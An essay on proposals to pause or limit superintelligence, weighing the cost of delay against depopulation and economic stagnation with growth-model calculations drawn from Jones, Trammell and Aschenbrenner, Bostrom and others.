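In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to agree on safety rules. The institute said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would not affect AI already on the market. It also admitted that new regulation would take longer than six months, so the pause was meant to start that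 work.

In 2025 the same institute organized a call to prohibit superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives two conditions for lifting the ban: broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support. The organizers favor AI tools for specific problems in health, energy and education. The signatories include Acemoglu, whose research found faster growth in places with fewer births.

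AI that only matched a typical scientist would not be superintelligence by this definition, so the ban might still allow AI that could make up for missing researchers. That limit could be hard to maintain, though, because AI that can do research can also help build better AI.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a stricter halt. The institute has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. The treaty, led by the United States and China, would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which they think might take decades. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a limit that several existing models exceed, and restrict research on better AI algorithms. It aims to stop progress before AI can automate AI research,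 so it would probably rule out advanced AI as well as superintelligence. People could keep using today's AI, but Scher and colleagues accept that the world would forgo some benefits of better systems.

In the newest proposal, made on November 30, 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

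A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limits that would stay in place until companies understood their models and could monitor them better, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. None of them wants a general halt. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI."

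| Proposal | Length | When it would end | Effect on AI already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter (2023) | At least six months | No fixed condition | None |
| Call for a prohibition (2025) | Open-ended | When scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public supports it | None; organizers favor AI tools |
| Draft treaty | Possibly decades | When developers can build superintelligence safely | Use continues, but large new training runs stop |
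| OpenAI leaders' limits (2026) | Open-ended | Limit by limit, as companies show enough safeguards | None proposed |

### The population timetable

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the world's population to peak in 2056, and the UN expects a peak in the mid-2080s. If the population then shrank by 1% a year, it would halve in another 69 years, around 2125 on the earlier forecast.

A ten-year delay that began in 2027 would therefore end about two decades before the earlier of the two peaks. A 30-year delay would end in 2057, a year after that peak. Either way, the world would have more people at the end of the delay than at the beginning. It would probably have more researchers too, since poorer countries are still training more of them.

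### What fewer people would cost during a delay

Jones's formula can show how much difference a shrinking population would make if the decline started at once. The following hypothetical example assumes that technology grows by 1% a year at first, ideas get harder to find at β = 3, researchers never duplicate one another's work (λ = 1), and AI gets no better during the delay. It compares a constant number of researchers with a number that falls by 1% a year along with the population.

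For a ten-year delay:

1. With a constant population, growth falls to 1%/(1 + 0.03 × 10) = 0.77% a year.
2. If the population shrinks, 90.5% of the researchers remain after ten years. Over the decade they do as much work as the original number would have done in about 9.5 years.
3. Growth then falls to 0.905%/(1 + 0.03 × 9.5) = 0.70% a year.
4. Income per person rises by a factor of 1.3^(1/3) ≈ 1.091 with a constant population and 1.285^(1/3) ≈ 1.087 with a shrinking one. The difference is about 0.4%.

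The same calculation for other delays gives:

| Length of delay | Growth at the end, constant population | Growth at the end, population falling 1% a year | Income lost to the smaller population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.97% | 0.96% | 0.005% |
| 10 years | 0.77% | 0.70% | 0.4% |
| 30 years | 0.53% | 0.42% | 2.2% |

After ten years, the shrinking population is about six months behind the constant one. After 30 years, it is about four years behind.

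Most of the slowdown again comes from ideas getting harder to find. In the ten-year example, growth drops by 0.30 percentage points, and it would drop by 0.23 points even with a constant population. This part of the slowdown is also a reason to want AI, but it depends on evidence about research productivity, not birth rates.

The result doesn't depend much on β over a period this short. If ideas did not get harder to find at all, the smaller population would cost about 0.5% of income after ten years and 4% after 30.

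The example measures only the damage from having fewer people. It leaves out whatever advanced AI would have discovered during the delay, which could be worth far more than 0.4% of income.

### How long before Jones's trap closes

A small loss could still matter if the delay pushed the world past a point of no return. Jones's trap would be such a point, because once total factor productivity growth falls to about 0.1% a year, having many more children is no longer worth the sacrifice.

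If the population falls by 1% a year, growth in the example reaches 0.1% after ln(13/4)/0.01 ≈ 118 years, when 4/13 of the researchers (about 31%) remain. With a constant population, it takes 300 years.

These figures are rough because Jones calculated the 0.1% threshold under different assumptions (λ = 0.75, β = 2 and a population that shrinks by 0.5% a year). On those assumptions, the trap is about 240 years away, or about 200 if TFP growth starts at 0.5% instead of 1%. With the same 0.5% decline but λ = 1 and β = 3, his equations give a lower threshold of about 0.07%, which growth takes around 220 years to reach.

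Even on the fastest of these timetables, a ten-year delay would use less than a tenth of the available time and a 30-year delay about a quarter. Governments could also try to raise birth rates during the delay. AI that could do research might revive growth even after the available time had run out.

### The argument that AI will arrive first

In *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022), Scott Alexander uses the same mismatch in timing to argue that people worry too much about depopulation. He thinks underpopulation could make life unpleasant in some countries but is certain that it won't drive humanity extinct.

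Alexander estimates very roughly that science needs ten times as many researchers every century to keep up its pace. Without that increase, innovation in 2100 might run at 10% of its current rate. A 30% smaller population would then reduce it to 7%, and he finds it hard to worry about the difference.

Jones's formula gives a higher figure for a constant population, with growth after a century still at a quarter of its starting rate. Alexander's comparison also understates the effect of population. Falling from 10% to 7% means losing almost a third of the discoveries people would still be making, which would matter a great deal if it lasted for centuries.

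He doesn't expect it to last, because he thinks technology will transform the world first. He puts the chance that neither AI nor genetic engineering for intelligence will have done so by 2100 at 5–10%. He writes that "2100 is not a real year," meaning that nobody can usefully plan for it, and compares worrying about underpopulation then to worrying about underpopulation on Mars.

Some of his population figures now look too high. He expected the world's population to keep growing for another 80 years, well past both peaks that forecasters now project. But his argument requires only that AI arrive before the decline has gone far.

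That leaves time for a temporary delay. If advanced AI would otherwise arrive in 2035, a 20-year delay would move it to 2055, still before either projected peak. The argument doesn't apply if people never build advanced AI, because then the technology that was supposed to make depopulation irrelevant might never come.

Sumner makes the weaker claim that once AI dominates the economy, it will be almost impossible to forecast fertility or anything else about society. He compares AI to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole that nobody can see past. If robots did nearly all the work, raising children might become cheap and enjoyable, or people might have so much entertainment that they would have even fewer children.

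This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of the distant future, but it doesn't show that a population decline would be harmless. Sumner also warns governments not to base their budgets on the hope that AI will make everyone rich, which he likens to counting on a lottery win. A delay would make that advice more important, because governments would have to rely on ordinary growth for longer.

### Countries that age sooner

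The problem is much more urgent in some countries than in the world as a whole. South Korea's population could eventually shrink by more than 3% a year. In the countries where fertility fell first, the ratio of people over 65 to people of working age is likely to double by 2050, so much of the pressure on pensions and hospitals will come in the next 10 to 20 years.

In those countries, output per worker has to rise by about 0.7% a year, or 7% in a decade, to keep income per person constant. In the worked example, technology improves by almost 9% over a ten-year delay, even with a shrinking population. Income per person would therefore hardly rise, and a government that had promised more generous pensions would struggle to pay for them.

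This is the best reason to worry about even a short delay, but much of the remedy doesn't depend on more capable AI. All four proposals would let hospitals, care homes and governments keep using today's AI and ordinary automation. Japan's plan for coping with labor shortages relies heavily on adopting such tools. Furman thinks only about a tenth of firms have learned to use AI well, so the rest could gain a lot without a better model. Governments can also raise the retirement age or admit more foreign workers.

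Existing AI is less useful for physical care, such as lifting a patient. A pause of a few years would probably make little difference to that work, because hospitals and care homes would need time to buy and test new machines anyway. A treaty lasting decades could do more harm. Scher and colleagues want to keep the restrictions on research narrow, but a very large new model for a care robot might exceed the limit on training.

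Alexander also argues that it is strange to fear both a shortage of workers and mass unemployment from AI. He expects scarce workers to earn more and employers to look harder for labor-saving machines. He is right that one occupation can't have both problems at once, but a country can have too few nurses and too many programmers. Higher wages for nurses would also make care more expensive for the people and governments who pay for it.

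### Delays that become permanent

Someone could accept the arithmetic for a ten-year delay and still oppose it because they think governments would keep renewing it. The proposals give some reason for this fear. Only the 2023 letter specified a number of months, and that was a minimum. The 2025 call sets two conditions that might never be met, since scientists may go on disagreeing about safety or the public may never want superintelligence.

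If the delay were renewed, the loss would grow faster than the length of the delay. In the worked example, population decline lowers income by 0.4% after ten years but by about 10% after 100, so a delay ten times as long would do more than 25 times as much damage. After 100 years, growth would be 0.13% a year with a shrinking population, compared with 0.25% with a constant one.

So depopulation is a much stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a delay that really ends. It might also be a reason to prefer a delay that expires unless governments vote to renew it. People deciding in 2037 or 2047 would know more than we do about birth rates and how much existing AI had helped. But automatic expiry could be dangerous if developers still didn't know how to control their systems by then.

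A delay could also end sooner than its supporters want. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they think another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They also worry that enforcement will become harder as AI methods improve and chips spread. A permanent halt would therefore require governments to cooperate for generations, so it is unlikely to happen by accident. But governments that built a system to enforce a pause might be reluctant to dismantle it.

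### Losing talent before losing people

Population totals may also miss the first signs of decline, because a country can lose young researchers, good universities or the willingness to fund risky work while its population is still growing. Falling birth rates reduce the number of students decades before they reduce the total population, and Hayashi argues that young workers do much of the research.

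Suppose fewer young scientists and weaker institutions reduced the effective number of researchers by 3% a year, three times as fast as the population shrinks in the main example. After a ten-year delay, growth would be 0.59% a year, and income would be about 1.1% lower than with a constant number of researchers. That loss is almost three times the one in the main example, but still small. After 30 years, it would be almost 6%.

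The formula leaves out some of what might go wrong. If a laboratory closes and its staff retire, a later government may need years to rebuild their skills, even with plenty of money. A library can preserve a description of an experiment more easily than the skill of carrying it out. Jones notes that some declining civilizations also lost fundamental ideas, although he thinks modern ways of storing knowledge may prevent this.

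These losses can start even during a short delay, but governments can prevent most of them without advanced AI by funding young scientists, recruiting researchers from abroad and keeping good laboratories open. Some of the damage may also come from AI that people already use, as when physics students have a model solve the calculations they used to learn from, and pausing the development of better models would not reverse that.

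## How the stagnation argument changes the cost assigned to delay

Delaying advanced AI could cost three different things, and arguments from stagnation often run them together.

- **Late benefits:** If AI would have found a cure for Alzheimer's disease in 2040 and finds it in 2050 instead, ten years of patients go without it. They lose as much in a growing economy as in a stagnant one.
- **A worsening world:** While people wait, the population may shrink, research may slow down and other dangers may grow.
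- **Permanence:** The delay may turn into a permanent ban, so that advanced AI never arrives.

Stagnation doesn't change the loss from AI's benefits arriving late. It does make the world worse during the wait, but only slightly over ten years. In the earlier worked example, a shrinking population reduces income by about 0.4% over that time. Stagnation matters most if the delay becomes permanent, because the harm from a permanent ban depends on how well people could live without AI.

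### An example that turns on permanence

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a future with safe advanced AI is worth 100 and a catastrophe that ends civilization is worth 0. Suppose also that AI built today has a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe and that a ten-year delay would halve that chance.

1. Building AI now is worth 0.90 × 100 = 90.
2. Building it after the delay is worth 0.95 × 100 = 95, minus 1 for late benefits, which leaves 94.
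3. A future in which AI never arrives is worth 60 if ordinary growth continues and 20 if growth fades away.
4. If the delay has a chance p of becoming permanent, it is worth (1 − p) × 94 + p × 60 with ordinary growth, or (1 − p) × 94 + p × 20 with stagnation.

| Chance that the delay becomes permanent | Value of delay if growth continues without AI | Value of delay if growth fades without AI |
|---|---|---|
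| 0% | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| 5% | 92.3 | 90.3 |
| 8% | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| 12% | 89.9 | 85.1 |

Delay is the better choice wherever the value is above 90. With ordinary growth, this is true if the chance that the delay becomes permanent is below about 12%, but with stagnation the chance must be below about 5%. For someone who puts the chance at 8%, the choice therefore depends on whether they accept the stagnation argument. Someone who is sure the delay will end can ignore that argument.

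The worsening world makes less difference. Taking off another full point for it lowers the limit under stagnation from 5.4% to 4.1%.

Beliefs about AI's dangers affect the case for delay much more than beliefs about stagnation do, so two people who agree about stagnation can still disagree about delay. If the chance of catastrophe were 50% now and 30% after the delay, for example, delay would be worth choosing even under stagnation, unless it had more than a 39% chance of becoming permanent.

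### What Alexander's forecast is about

Scott Alexander forecast a "short and grim" future "if we never get AI" in an essay he wrote after a 2023 debate about pausing AI. The forecast is about going without AI permanently, rather than delaying it. He thinks humanity would most likely destroy itself with synthetic biology. If it doesn't, he expects stagnation, growing authoritarianism and collapsing fertility to impoverish the world. He gives a more than 50% chance that, without AI, we will be dead or heading toward conditions like Venezuela's within 100 years, and about a 20% chance that AI destroys the world.

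The two figures measure different things. Venezuela is poor and badly governed, but a country in that state can recover. Alexander doesn't divide his 50% between extinction and decline, so the figure can't show that having no AI is more dangerous than having it. One reader also objected that the articles Alexander linked as evidence described slower progress or political intolerance rather than collapse, and that one of them played down the fertility problem.

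Alexander himself was willing to consider a pause. He expected these troubles to take generations to become a crisis. When he tried drastic limits on computing power in a forecasting tool, the arrival of transformative AI moved from 2040 to 2070 at the latest, which somewhat reassured him. He wrote that short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much to the risk of social collapse.

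*Introducing Plan A* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the length of a delay. The longer people work on safety, the less dangerous AI becomes. Meanwhile, the risks AI could reduce, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and collapsing fertility, keep growing. At some point, another year of waiting adds more risk than it removes. It estimates that this point is "decades and not centuries" away.

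### Stagnation as a danger in itself

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that a stalled civilization stays exposed to catastrophe for longer. He compares humanity to a climber partway up a cliff without a rope. A climber who stays put will eventually tire and fall, and only the top is safe. Similarly, a civilization that stalled today would keep the means to destroy itself without ever developing defenses against them.

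The risk from stagnation depends on how long it lasts. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% a year, civilization has a 99% chance of surviving ten years, a 90% chance of surviving a century and a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. The cumulative risk would take about 223 years to reach 20%, which is Alexander's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from AI. MacAskill's argument therefore gives a strong reason to avoid stagnation that lasts for millennia, but little reason to avoid a ten-year delay.

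#### How faster growth can lower total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give a similar argument a mathematical form. They assume that the hazard rate, the chance per year that human activity destroys civilization, depends on the level of technology. Adding up the hazard rate over all future years gives the cumulative risk, X, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−X). If the world gets through a dangerous stage of technology in 10 years instead of 20, that stage adds half as much to X. Moving faster improves the chance of survival only if a safer stage follows, because otherwise catastrophe is certain at any speed.

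They expect a safer stage because people get richer. As incomes rise, extra consumption matters less to people and survival matters more, so they are willing to give up more for safety. In the model,

hazard rate = c × A^a × x^b

- A is the level of technology, and x is the share of potential output that people consume instead of sacrificing it for safety.
- c is a constant.
- a measures how much technology adds to the danger, and b measures how much restraint reduces it.

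With a = 1 and b = 2, suppose technology doubles and people keep consuming the same amount. Then x halves, and the hazard rate is 2 × (1/2)² = half its old level. At first people are too poor to hold their consumption steady, so the hazard rate rises with technology. Later they are rich enough to do so, and it falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, and economists describe a similar curve for pollution. In this model, civilization can survive indefinitely only if doubling people's consumption more than halves the value they get from an extra dollar.

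In their illustration, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today, peaks about 25 years from now and leaves a 65% chance of long-term survival. Leaping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Freezing all technology at today's level for ten years would add 10 × 0.1% = 1% to the cumulative risk and lower the chance of survival to about 64.4%. On these numbers, even a total freeze would be worth it if it raised the chance of surviving the arrival of AI from 90% to 91%.

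Permanent stagnation would make catastrophe inevitable because the hazard rate would never fall. Growth that slows without stopping could also be fatal. With the numbers used in the illustration, long-term survival requires technology to grow faster than the fifth power of time. In Jones's model with a constant population and β = 3, technology eventually grows only with the cube root of time, so the hazard rate would fall far too slowly. However, this threat to survival plays out over a much longer period than any proposed delay.

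#### When faster growth raises total risk

The result can reverse if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. Suppose scientists must run ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of ending civilization. The total risk is 1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%, whether the experiments take ten years or one. If rushing doubles the risk of each, the total rises to 18.3%. Speed can also reduce risk, because one safeguard may cover several experiments at once, as when a city tests its wastewater for new germs. But many fears about AI concern the first system that its developers can't control, and rushing seems likely to increase that danger.

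Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that every technology speeds up together. In one of their examples without this assumption, safeguards improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of survival drops from positive to zero. A delay to AI would also be uneven, since it would hold back one technology while work on vaccines or AI safety continues. It would slow other fields only to the extent that AI would have done their research.

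Finally, governments have to respond sensibly to growing danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could stop people from shifting effort into safety. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about an early draft of the model, argues that countries that fear conquest will spend money on dangerous weapons however rich they become. If countries see AI as a weapon, more wealth alone will not make them careful with it.

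In the first draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner warned that even short-term stagnation could substantially shorten humanity's future. In the latest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) claim more cautiously that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. The business newsletter 2PM, in *Strategy* (2026), treats this as a refutation of pausing, but a safest rate above zero could still be lower than the current rate. Passages that 2PM quotes from the paper also allow for faster growth to raise the risk from new experiments.

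In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth makes the world safer largely because it leads governments to regulate dangerous technologies severely sooner. They recommend measures that target particular risks without slowing progress much in general. A short delay to the most dangerous AI systems could fit that description, while a ban on all AI research probably would not.

### The case for slower growth

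The same wealth effect can support caution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that in standard economic models, societies put more weight on safety and less on growth as they get richer. It concludes that, other things equal, safety deserves more consideration than faster growth. Rich countries might therefore reasonably give up some growth now.

According to the newsletter article *AI acceleration*, Jones finds that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction if people are very averse to risk. He makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer, because longer lives directly offset the danger to life.

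Safeguards also take time to develop, and more money can't always speed that up. Researchers have to test methods for controlling AI, and governments have to train inspectors and negotiate treaties. If AI improves faster than they can do this work, extra wealth will come too late to help.

The other main argument for caution is that people may be able to reverse a slowdown but not extinction. A government that delays AI and then sees research fading can lift the delay. In the earlier worked example, a shrinking population costs 2.2% of income over 30 years, and AI arriving then could make up the loss. Even Hanson, who expects centuries of decline, thinks growth will eventually restart. If two mistakes look equally likely and equally harmful in the short run, it is better to risk the one people can correct.

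The argument that a delay can be reversed weakens as the delay gets longer. People may forget skills, or reach Jones's trap, where raising birth rates is no longer worth the sacrifice. A nuclear war during the delay also could not be undone. Reversibility is therefore a reason to prefer a delay to immediate development, but not to accept a permanent ban.

A comment on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* adds that the case for growth depends on where the world stands on the risk curve. If risk is low today and the coming peak is very high, stagnating might be better than continuing to grow. Trammell and Aschenbrenner would answer that even a low risk, if it persists, eventually leads to catastrophe. But that could take a very long time, which people could use to find a safer way to grow.

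### Bostrom's comparison and Häggström's reply

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that the world without superintelligence is not safe either. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects the risk from technologies other than AI to grow. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His simplest calculation covers only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Building it immediately would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

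He then asks how long to wait if AI gets safer over time. The answer is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the chance of catastrophe today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The death rates before and after superintelligence are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe by 10% a year, r is about 0.105. The best delay is then about eight months if p is 20%, and about nine years if p is 50%.

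In this calculation, almost all of the loss from waiting comes from people dying before the cures arrive. They would die in a fast-growing economy too, so Bostrom's main result depends very little on stagnation.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calls the accelerationism in Bostrom's paper abhorrent. He agrees that a well-behaved superintelligence could probably extend life enormously, but in *Full speed ahead!* he objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many people alive today care about, and says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks developers should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life.

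Bostrom acknowledges that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations. When he posted the paper online, he wrote that he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimizing existential risk but might never get it done.

A rough version shows how much the omission matters. Suppose we care only whether civilization survives, and replace the individual death rate with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard rate of 0.1% a year, which falls to zero once AI succeeds. If the danger from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from eight months to about 29 years. If stagnation made the world more dangerous and raised the hazard rate to 0.5% a year, the best wait would fall to about 14 years.

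Neither figure is a recommendation, since nobody knows whether safety work can keep reducing the risk by 10% every year. Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest once researchers have the actual system to study, so he favors moving quickly until that point, then pausing for months or perhaps a few years before full deployment.

### What could make a delay permanent

Bostrom also describes how a pause could go on forever without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, and always better off waiting a few more decades. When those decades have passed, their successors are in the same position and postpone AI again.

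He thinks the risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. A leading company that pauses to make its system safer has to resume work when its competitors catch up. A government moratorium can last longer. An international ban, like the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, is the most likely to become permanent, because no country would be left to continue the work.

Thiel fears the body that would enforce such a ban. He observes that most of the world already defers to US regulators on new drugs and nuclear reactors, so an inventor they reject can't go and build a reactor in Argentina. A world authority over AI could block progress in the same way, and no competing country could show what everyone was missing. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* also warns that a global government strong enough to enforce a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. If that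 is right, a permanent ban would be worth even less than the 20 points in the example, because people would lose their freedom as well as growth.

Alexander thinks the fear of world dictatorship is silly, because global treaties usually fail when countries don't sign them or when they don't work. He is less willing to rule out governments stopping AI by accident, and notes that California has practically banned building houses without becoming a police state. Matthew Barnett, who took part in the 2023 debate, replied that a ban on AI, unlike one on houses, would have to cover every country.

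The history of arms control suggests that a ban is more likely to end too early than to last forever. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and that the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. He doesn't estimate how likely a ban is to be permanent, but these examples are a reason to think the chance is low for a treaty between rivals.

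The plan he describes there, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would also make a permanent delay less harmful. The United States and China would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They would allow AI as capable as the best human scientists by the mid-2030s, keep it in guarded data centers and have it work on AI safety, medicine and other problems. If they could control those systems, a shortage of human researchers would matter much less, even if superintelligence never came.
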